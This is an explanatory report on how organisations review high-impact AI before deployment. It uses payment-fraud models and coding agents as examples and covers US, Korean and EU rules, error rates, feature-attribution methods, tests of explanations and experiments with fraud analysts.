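# Reviewing high-impact AI before deployment: explainability, human oversight and failure modes in fraud detection and agentic coding

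## What counts as a high-impact use, and the two examples used here

A pre-deployment review is an organisation's assessment of an AI system before the system makes, or helps to make, consequential decisions. A bank may need one for a model that blocks payments, and a welfare agency for software that flags possibly fraudulent claims. A software company may need one for a coding agent, an AI system that plans work, edits files, runs commands and proposes code changes with limited human input. Reviewers must answer three questions.

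1. Can the people who rely on an output, and the people it affects, find out why the system produced it, and does the explanation match what the system computed?
2. At which points must a person approve before an output takes effect, and can that person catch a mistake there?
3. In what ways could the system, or the people and software around it, fail and do harm, and what would prevent or limit each failure?

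Answering a review's questions properly takes time and money, so governments that require reviews do so only for some uses, and they differ on which ones.

### The American test

The US federal government's term is "high-impact AI". Its current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent to federal departments and agencies in April 2025. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, counted AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for what an agency decides or does, and when the consequences are legal, binding, material or significant for at least one of six things:

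- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

Whether a use counts as high-impact depends on how far a decision rests on the model's output and how much that decision matters. Both are determined by the use rather than the model. The same language model can draft a press release and rank asylum applications, but only the ranking is a candidate for a high-impact use.

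The memorandum also lists fifteen categories in which OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for what the agency does. The categories range from medical diagnosis to the movements of robots. One includes detecting fraud against government services and deciding penalties over benefits, and another covers the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must say so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse that finding at any time.

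For a high-impact use, an agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

- **Testing before deployment.** The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or data still has to test, for instance by querying the service and observing the outputs.
- **A written impact assessment.** It covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the schedule for reassessment, the costs, the findings of an independent reviewer, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.
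- **Monitoring after deployment**, designed to pick up changes in the system, the data or the setting.
- **Training** for the people who operate the system.
- **Human oversight** suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- **Timely human review and a chance to appeal**, when appropriate, for those whom a decision harms.
- **A way for users and the public to give feedback**, where appropriate.

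If a use does not comply, the agency must stop it safely. However, the chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, on the ground that following it would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and can also exempt a small, short pilot. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually, even if it belongs to a kind of use that they otherwise certify on a form.

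Most of the argument is about the words "principal basis". Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Employment decisions are on the presumed list, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will strongly influence who gets the job, yet none of the minimum practices would apply to it.

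The objection seems right, at least on procedure. OPM's argument works only if officials really do review independently, but an agency that relies on it can skip the testing and monitoring that could show whether they do. A benefits agency could make the same argument about its fraud model, since a member of staff looks at every flagged claim.

### South Korea and the European Union

South Korea uses the same term in its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Under the definition given by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, the system must be likely to have a significant impact on, or pose a risk to, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and its operator must use it in one of the listed areas. Bizhankook, a Korean news outlet, gives ten: energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear energy, criminal investigation,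 employment, loan screening, transport, public services and education. The government can add areas by presidential decree, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Enforcement is lenient at first, as the government had promised a guidance period of more than a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act to Take Effect in 2 Days*.

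The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) shows that Korea has one main tier, while the EU has four: prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk. The EU's "high-risk" tier is the closest match to Korea's "high-impact". The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party safety assessment, or it can have a use on a closed list, Annex III. A provider can exempt a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for someone else's assessment. The provider makes this judgment itself, and has to document and register it. A system that profiles people, meaning it processes personal data automatically to evaluate them, can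 never be exempted.

The EU's position on human involvement is nearly the opposite of OPM's. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a system's intended purpose decides whether it is on the high-risk list, and a provider cannot take it out of the high-risk class simply by adding a person to the process. The person's role can at most help show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

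Those duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the EU AI Act's *Article 6* applies from 2 August 2028. The guidelines were still a draft for consultation in May 2026, so the details below could change.

### Fraud detection at the boundary

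Credit scoring is on the EU list because a score determines a person's access to money, housing, electricity and telephone service and, according to a recital to the EU AI Act, can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. Point 5(b) of the Act's *Annex III* covers systems meant to judge or score individuals' creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

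That exception takes systems out of point 5(b) only. A model that scores payments for fraud does not estimate whether anyone will repay a loan, so it would fall outside point 5(b) anyway. The exception matters more for tools such as those that spot forged income statements in loan applications. Under the European Commission's draft, such a tool stays outside the point if its main purpose is detecting fraud, even if the lender later uses its output to judge credit. But on the law firm William Fry's reading, a credit-scoring system that can also help to detect fraud remains high-risk unless the fraud part is properly a separate system with its own purpose.

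None of this helps a welfare agency, because point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission's draft includes an example that closely matches this case, in which a system flags benefit applications that show signs of fraud and a case handler then takes over and decides. The system is still high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

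The same model, then, could be high-risk in a benefits office and unlisted in a bank. The difference may seem small to the person affected, since a frozen account can stop them paying rent just as a suspended benefit can. Leaving aside the lists in the three regimes, a definition that fits the substance of all three is that a high-impact use of AI is one whose output is a main basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services, or critical assets. A bank's model that blocks payments by itself meets this definition, even though M-25-21 binds only federal agencies and the EU list doesn't include the model.

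### A coding agent at the boundary

No list of high-impact uses includes coding agents, but one can be high-impact because of what it has permission to change. An agent that can only correct spelling in documentation is not a serious candidate. If the same agent has credentials for the live database of a benefits system, its output can determine whether thousands of people get paid. That use could qualify under M-25-21 because it affects access to government services. One of the categories presumed to be high-impact is also close to software work. It covers designing, building or testing systems that would pose a significant risk to safety if they failed.

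The EU list is narrower here. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In the European Commission's draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the operator must be one that a member state has identified as critical. A fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre qualifies, but a tool that manages the centre's trouble tickets does not. On that reading, a coding agent that wiped a cloud provider's customer data would probably fall outside point 2, because it has no protective function and the damage is not physical.

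The draft closes one gap by counting several AI components that together serve a listed purpose as one system, including agents that work through linked actions. A provider could not take an automated eligibility check off the list by dividing it among five agents.

### From payment to decision

Suppose a customer orders a transfer of €900 to someone she has never paid before. The bank's software collects inputs such as the amount, the device, the time of day, the age of the payee's account and the customer's usual habits. The model turns them into a score, say between 0 and 1, where a higher score means fraud is more likely. A simple rule then compares the score with two thresholds, for example 0.2 and 0.9.

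Below 0.2 the transfer goes through automatically. Above 0.9 the bank declines it automatically, without staff review. Scores in between form the review band, where a transfer waits for an analyst, the person who decides individual flagged transactions or claims. The analyst looks at the score, the account's history and perhaps an explanation of the score, and may telephone the customer before releasing or blocking the money. The analyst passes difficult cases to a senior investigator, who may freeze the account or involve the police. A benefits office follows a similar sequence, except that a high score should open an investigation rather than end a claim.

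Weeks later, customers report some of the frauds that the system let through, and the bank can use these reports to retrain the model. The bank learns much less from automatic declines, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the payment had gone ahead.

### Counting the errors

The base rate is the share of all cases that are fraud, and in payments it is very low. In this example, 200 of 100,000 transfers are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.2%, and a model flags some of the transfers. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

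| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,158 | 98,842 | 100,000 |

The 998 honest transfers that the model flags are false positives. The 40 frauds that it misses are false negatives. Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged transfers that are fraud, here 160 out of 1,158, or about 14%. About six out of seven flagged customers have done nothing wrong, although the model wrongly flags only 1% of honest transfers.

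Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure because a model that never flagged anything would be right 99.8% of the time, compared with about 99.0% for this model.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the model. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and a share *f* of honest cases wrongly flagged:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If *r* stays at 80% and *f* at 1% but the base rate rises to 5%, precision rises from 14% to 81%. A vendor's precision figure from one client's data may therefore be a poor guide to the precision the next client will get. Raising the threshold normally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. The organisation has to decide which is worse, because the model's inputs contain no information about the harm a blocked rent payment does to a tenant.

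### From instruction to release

A coding agent's work has more stages, and they vary more from one task to the next.

1. **Instruction.** A software engineer describes a task, for example fixing a fault that charges some customers twice.
2. **Plan.** The agent reads the relevant code and drafts a list of steps, which the engineer may or may not inspect.
3. **Tool calls in a sandbox.** The agent asks for specific operations, such as opening a file, editing it or running the tests, and chooses its next step from each result. These tool calls run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and commands the agent can reach.
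4. **Requests to go beyond the sandbox.** The agent may need to download a package or query a live database. An approver, the person who allows or refuses what the agent proposes, answers the request, unless the organisation has set a rule that answers it automatically.
5. **Pull request.** The agent submits its changes as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes for others to review before it joins the main codebase. Automated tests run on it as well.
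6. **Merge.** The changes become part of the main codebase.
7. **Release.** The new version goes to the computers that serve customers.

Up to the third stage, a mistake does little harm because the engineer can throw the sandbox away. After release, it may do a great deal of harm. Engineers can usually restore the previous version of a program within minutes, but that does not recover deleted records or money already sent.

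The fraud model makes one narrow decision millions of times, so a bank can estimate its recall and precision from past cases. A coding agent takes long chains of varied actions, so no single error rate describes them well. But software that screens the agent's commands for dangerous ones has the same base-rate problem as fraud detection. Most commands are harmless, so most alarms may be false, and each alarm interrupts an approver.

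### Who does what

Both examples involve the same four roles. The developer builds or configures the AI system. The reviewer, a person or body, assesses it before deployment. Analysts and approvers handle individual cases once it is running. The risk owner accepts, by name, the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards.

M-25-21 keeps several of these roles separate. The independent reviewer must work within the agency but must not have taken part in the development. The reviewer's comments go into the impact assessment and to the person who accepts the risk, who then signs. Vought also encouraged agencies to give responsibility for accepting the risk to officials who answer for the programme's results, so that those who gain from a quick deployment are also accountable if it goes badly. In a small company, one person may have to fill two of the roles. Developer and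 reviewer are the worst two to combine, because people checking their own work tend to miss the same things they missed when they made it.

Analysts and approvers have less control than their place in the process suggests. An analyst can release one customer's transfer but cannot change the threshold that stopped it, and an approver can refuse a command but seldom decides what the sandbox permits. It is easy to blame them for a bad design after an accident, particularly where the law is vague about who has which duties. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, a ZDNet Korea article on confusion over the Korean Act, reported criticism that it is unclear which duties fall on whom and that there is no adequate procedure for settling responsibility when an AI acts by itself and causes an accident.

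## What it means to explain a model's score, and how an explanation is tested

Suppose an online shop's fraud model gives a card payment a score of 0.70, and the shop declines every payment above 0.60. The payment came from a device the customer had never used, and the delivery address was unusual for her. Explainability is the extent to which people can find out why the model produced that score, in terms that are useful to them and match what the model computed. It is easy to confuse with transparency, traceability and justification, but any of the four can be present without the others. Transparency is about what the shop discloses about the model, traceability is about what it logs for each payment, and justification is about whether it was right to decline this one.

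| Property | The declined payment with this property alone |
|---|---|
| Transparency | The shop's website states that a model scores payments and lists the data it uses. Nobody kept a record of this payment or can account for its score, and the customer was honest. |
| Traceability | A log holds the inputs, the model version, the score and the threshold, so engineers can reproduce the 0.70 exactly. They cannot tell which inputs mattered, customers do not know that the model exists, and this customer was honest. |
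| Explainability | The fraud team's screen showed correctly how far the device and the address raised the score. Nobody saved it, customers do not know about the model, and this customer was honest. |
| Justification | The payer was a thief. The shop disclosed nothing, logged nothing and cannot explain the score. |

An accurate explanation can make a wrong decision look sound. The device was new and the address was unusual, so someone who reads those reasons may not ask whether the customer had moved house and bought a phone. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) assess predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world, separately from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an explanation fits the model. Their third criterion is relevance to a particular audience. An engineer looking for a bug and a customer who wants her order need different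 explanations of the same 0.70 score, regardless of what the law entitles the customer to hear.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings according to what each member contributed. Here the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the rise in the score above its usual level.

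The calculation uses the scores the model gives when some inputs have this payment's values and the rest have typical ones. Suppose the scores for the declined payment are as follows.

| Inputs that take this payment's values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither (the base score) | 0.10 |
| New device only | 0.30 |
| Unusual address only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Write *v*(*S*) for the score when only the inputs in a set *S* take the payment's values, *s* for the number of inputs in *S*, and *n* for the number of inputs altogether. The Shapley value of input *i* is

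φ(*i*) = Σ [ *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The right-hand bracket is what *i* adds to the inputs already in *S*. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average contribution of *i* over every order of adding the inputs.

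Two inputs can come in only two orders. The new device adds 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 if it comes first and 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 if it comes second, for an average of 0.35. The address adds 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 if it comes first and 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 if it comes second, for an average of 0.25. The two averages sum to 0.60, which is the rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

The device alone adds 0.20 and the address alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.30, half of that rise, appears only when they occur together, and the formula splits it equally between them. A fraud investigator may care most about this combined effect, but the resulting figures of 0.35 and 0.25 don't show it.

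Real models have many more inputs, and the number of sets doubles with each one, so 30 inputs have more than a billion sets. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, makes the calculation practical by sampling, and it has a fast exact version for models built from decision trees. Someone must also decide what counts as a typical value. SHAP normally takes this baseline from the training data. A €900 payment may be ordinary for the shop but very unusual for this customer, so the amount can get quite different attributions depending on whether the baseline is all payments or her own past payments.

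### Fitting a simple formula nearby

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, approximates the model around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the payment, gets the model's score for each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. LIME presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

The coefficients depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. If all four rows of the table above count equally, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.35 for the device and 0.25 for the address, the same as the Shapley values. If the fit gives almost all its weight to the original and the copies that differ from it in one respect, the coefficients approach 0.50 and 0.40, because a familiar device would lower the score from 0.70 to 0.20 and a familiar address would lower it to 0.30. Both pairs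 are correct but measure different things, and a bar chart on an analyst's screen does not show which pair it displays.

### Stating what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The software searches for the hypothetical payment closest to the original that scores below the threshold. In the example, it might report that the payment would have scored 0.20 and gone through if it had come from a device the customer had used before.

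Anyone with access to the model can check that claim by scoring the altered payment. But the shop could also have truthfully told the customer that using her usual address would have lowered the score to 0.30. The explanation she gets depends on how the developer chose to measure "closest". Some counterfactuals are also useless to an honest customer because she can't act on them, for example by making her account older. Others would help a thief avoid detection next time.

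### Models that people can read

The alternative is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. A scorecard gives points for each input and adds them up. An explainable boosting machine, a design from Microsoft Research, replaces the points with curves that it learns from data:

total = constant + Σ *f*(one input) + Σ *g*(a pair of inputs)

A fixed formula then turns the total into a probability. Anyone can plot each curve and see what it contributes at any value. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explanation of a single prediction as exact, because the prediction is the sum of the contributions. On a simple additive scale, a readable version of the example would start at 0.10, then add 0.20 for the new device, 0.10 for the address and 0.30 for the two together, a figure the Shapley values did not show.

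An exact explanation can still be hard to understand. A model with 200 inputs and dozens of input pairs has hundreds of curves. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, criticise the habit of calling a model interpretable just because it belongs to a certain family. People can also trust a readable model too much. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, cite experiments in which supposedly interpretable models left people less able to detect and correct the model's mistakes.

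### Four tests that need no users

**Fidelity** is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. With LIME, a reviewer can compare the linear formula's predictions with the model's scores on nearby payments. The same comparison shows the limits of Shapley values. Used as a formula, they would predict 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 for a payment with a new device and a normal address, but the model gives 0.30. The values still add up exactly for the declined payment, so a correct total is weak evidence of fidelity. Krishna and colleagues describe another method, which is to remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how far its performance falls. This is impossible if a vendor does not share the model.

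**Stability** is whether similar cases get similar explanations. A reviewer can change a transaction's amount by one euro, or rerun a sampling method with a new random seed, and measure how much the attributions change. The reviewer should also record the score each time, because if the score jumps at €900, a faithful explanation should change sharply there too. The warning sign is an explanation that changes when the score doesn't.

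**Agreement between methods** is harder to interpret. Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what counts as a disagreement and used their answers to define six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position. Sign agreement counts shared inputs only if they have the same direction of effect, and signed rank agreement requires the same position as well. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of inputs the user chooses. If SHAP's top three are device, address and amount, and LIME's are address, device and hour, their feature agreement is two thirds and their rank agreement is zero. High agreement is only partly reassuring, because two methods can share a flaw.

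The most basic check is whether an explanation **depends on the model**. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for methods that highlight parts of an image. For fraud detection, a reviewer scrambles the model's parameters, or retrains it on randomly shuffled fraud labels, and explains the same payments again. If the explanations hardly change, they do not describe what the original model learned.

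Explanations can also change when a reviewer would want them to stay the same. Account age and the time since a customer's first order carry nearly the same information, so a model may rely on one after one training run and on the other after the next, with equal accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every input). They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income can rank first in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half.

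A shop that retrains its model every month could therefore start giving different reasons for its decisions even though neither its customers nor the fraudsters had changed. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 separately trained models, which cuts reversals to below 1% and shows near-equal inputs as ties. The average better reflects what the data support, but it does not explain how the one model that declined the payment reached its decision.

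### Testing explanations on people

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's widely used scheme has three levels of evaluation. Functionally grounded evaluation, which includes the four tests above, involves no people. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. For example, volunteers might see a payment and an explanation and try to guess the model's score. In application-grounded evaluation, the people who will use the explanations test them while doing their real job.

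Each level of testing costs more than the one before, but results from the cheaper levels are poor predictors of how well explanations help in real use. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, cite work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who found that neither users' success at guessing a model's output nor their ratings of the explanations predicted how well the explanations helped them with an actual decision. The result on guessing is not very surprising, because a fraud analyst can already see the model's score and has to work out whether the payment is fraudulent.

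An experiment with real users can still be badly designed. Lundberg and colleagues tested a system that warned five anaesthetists of dangerously low oxygen during surgery and explained its warnings. The doctors predicted low oxygen better with the system than without it. But Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that no group saw the warnings without explanations, so the improvement might have come entirely from the warnings. A sound trial needs that comparison, along with the real task, real data, the intended users and enough cases to detect a difference. The next section covers trials of this kind with professional fraud analysts.

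### The case against explaining a black box afterwards

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Her argument, with the support that later work has given it, runs roughly like this:

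1. An explanation produced afterwards is a separate and simpler account of the model. If it matched the model everywhere it would be the model, so it must be wrong somewhere.
2. The people who rely on it cannot tell where it is wrong.
3. A readable model avoids the problem, because its explanation is the model.
4. On tabular data, meaning rows and columns such as payment records, a readable model is usually about as accurate.
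5. An organisation that uses a black box for such decisions therefore accepts a risk of misleading explanations for little or no benefit.

The claim that an explanation must be wrong somewhere holds for LIME, whose linear formula only approximates the model. It fits other methods less well. A counterfactual is a fact about the model that one query can confirm. Shapley values correctly summarize a calculation, as an average summarizes a list, though they leave out detail. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), citing Rudin, says more cautiously that methods such as SHAP and LIME may be unfaithful to the model's reasoning.

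Krishna and colleagues provide the main evidence that users can't tell which explanation to trust. Of the 25 people they interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They then applied six methods to models trained on two tabular datasets, one about criminal defendants and one about loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for a simple logistic regression. In a follow-up survey, 86% of responses about how to settle such conflicts amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or "I don't know".

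The survey result is more worrying than the disagreement. SHAP and LIME can differ because they answer different questions, as they did over the new device, and someone who knows this can choose between them, but most respondents had no principled way to choose. The experiment probably overstates how much conflict a fraud team would see, because four of the six methods rely on gradients (the slopes of a model's output with respect to its inputs), and the boosted decision trees common in work with tabular data have no useful gradients.

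### What an attribution cannot establish

A deeper objection is that even a perfectly computed attribution may not answer the question that people ask of it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied questions about how a model behaves close to a given case, such as whether a slightly larger amount would raise or lower the score. They considered every attribution method with two properties:

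- It is *complete*: the attributions sum to the difference between this case's score and the average score over the baseline.
- It is *linear*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get by itself.

SHAP has both. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously over a range around its actual value, and that the baseline includes values outside that range. The type of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

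Now suppose that a user must decide, from the attribution alone, which of two descriptions of the model's nearby behaviour is true. Call one the default and the other the alternative. Specificity is the guaranteed chance of keeping the default when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of choosing the alternative when that is true. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

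A coin toss gives 0.5 for each and so already reaches this limit. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee anything better.

A model with one input, the payment amount, shows why. Completeness requires the attribution for a €900 payment to equal that payment's score minus the average score. If the two scores are equal, the attribution is zero, whether the score is flat around €900 or climbing steeply. The user wants to know how the score changes near €900, but the attribution depends on the model's scores for amounts far from it.

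The guarantee covers the worst case among all possible models, and explanation methods might do better on models trained on real data. To find out, the team trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP almost always performed about as well as guessing, at predicting which way a score would move and at identifying which inputs it was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

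For a fraud model made of boosted trees, this evidence is indirect because the experiments used only neural networks. A tree model's output moves in steps, so it does not strictly satisfy the theorem's flexibility assumption, although many small steps can approximate a slope. Yes-or-no inputs such as "new device" also fall outside the theorem because they do not vary continuously. But it is just as easy to mistake their attributions for the effect of changing the input. In the example, the device's attribution is 0.35, but a familiar device would lower the score by 0.50.

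### Replies in defence of explaining afterwards

Bilodeau and colleagues themselves give the best reply, which is to define the question exactly and then test the model on it directly. A reviewer who wants to know what a familiar device would do to the score can score the payment again with a familiar device. This takes many queries when many inputs can change together, but it is feasible. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether changes of 5% in any of ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. For a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 queries would detect the sensitivity more than 90% of the time and never report it falsely.

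Another reply is that explanations can be useful without being authoritative. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats them as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model, and proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Using explanations as one signal among several seems reasonable, for instance when a developer uses SHAP to notice that a model relies heavily on a customer number. Training for agreement is riskier, because it could remove the visible conflict without making the explanations more faithful.

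A readable model such as an explainable boosting machine explains each decision exactly, but its reasons could still change after retraining, because it can shift weight from one correlated input to another. Caraker and colleagues' result applies to any type of model in which correlated inputs can swap places between training runs.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

The rest of Rudin's case depends on how accurate simple models can be. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and co-authors, argues that a great many real datasets have models that are both simple and accurate. Jesus and colleagues wrote in the same year that simpler models generally predict much worse than deep networks or large collections of decision trees. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes mixed results from earlier experiments,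 with a limited loss of accuracy on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks and no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in a study of public policy problems.

Recent comparisons favour the explainable boosting machine. Most measure performance by AUC, which for a fraud model would be the probability that a random fraud scores higher than a random honest payment. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine had an average AUC of 0.9188 over 40 datasets, compared with 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost, two leading kinds of boosted trees. Its lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. The published averages imply that on the 24 real datasets, the three models' average AUCs differed by at most about 0.001.

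*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a similar result on data from a large health survey. The explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.8430, the same as XGBoost. TabICL, a tabular foundation model, reached 0.8440. Such models are trained on many other tables in advance and then make predictions for a new one without further training. The explainable boosting machine scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

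The broadest comparison is less flattering. TabArena is a public benchmark that ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a gap of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. Its other main measure, improvability, is how much lower the best method's error is than the given model's, on average. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, list these results for the 38 classification datasets:

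| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Readable | 1,070 | 32.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable | 1,302 | 22.1% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,365 | 20.1% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,929 | 4.1% |

The results for every model except LimiX-2 came from tuning and combining several versions. Based on these ratings, LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 66% of datasets, but usually by a small margin, since their improvability figures are close. Without tuning, the explainable boosting machine was slightly ahead of XGBoost. The plain linear model, the closest in the table to a scorecard, was far behind.

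How much performance a developer loses by choosing a readable model therefore depends on which readable model and which black box are compared. Replacing boosted trees with an explainable boosting machine seems to reduce performance only a little. The best foundation models perform much better than explainable boosting machines, but they also outperform boosted trees by most of that margin. Trying more than one readable design is also worthwhile, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking.

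This evidence does not settle the question for fraud detection. *TabArena* (2025) is meant for small and medium-sized tables whose rows do not depend on time, and only two of its 51 datasets have more than 100,000 rows. Payment data contain millions of rows in time order, and fraudsters change their methods. AUC also averages over every possible threshold, while a bank or shop uses one or two. In the earlier example of 100,000 transfers, raising the share of honest ones wrongly flagged from 1.0% to 1.1% would affect about 100 more customers but might barely change the AUC. A reviewer can ask the developer to train an explainable boosting machine on the same data and compare the two models on later payments, at the thresholds the organisation will use. If the explainable model misses two more frauds in those 100,000 transfers, its exact explanations may well be worth that loss.

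## Do explanations help fraud analysts decide?

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments on one online retailer's fraud system. The same three professional analysts reviewed real past payments in both. Explanations did not reliably improve their decisions in either experiment, compared with the model's score alone. The score itself lowered the analysts' accuracy in the first experiment but raised it in the second.

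The retailer's model gives each payment a score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those that score above 617 (3.2%). Analysts decide the payments in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules flag. The experiments therefore concern the cases where the model's score is least conclusive.

### The first experiment: half the payments were fraudulent

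Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 payments from the review band so that half were fraudulent. The analysts could only approve or decline. They judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's score added, then 900 with the score and an explanation. The explanations came in equal numbers from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six inputs that had moved the score most, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green.

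| Information shown | Accuracy | Recall | Honest payments declined | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The analysts' accuracy fell from 62.0% to 51.0% once they saw the score, hardly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The fall has a p-value of 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time if the score made no difference. Jesus and colleagues counted anything below 0.10 as significant, a more lenient threshold than the usual 0.05. The evidence that the score saved time is stronger (p < 0.01).

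Analysts' accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but none of these gains was significant, even at the lenient threshold. Analysts were significantly faster with any of the three explanations than with the data alone, but not faster than with the score alone.

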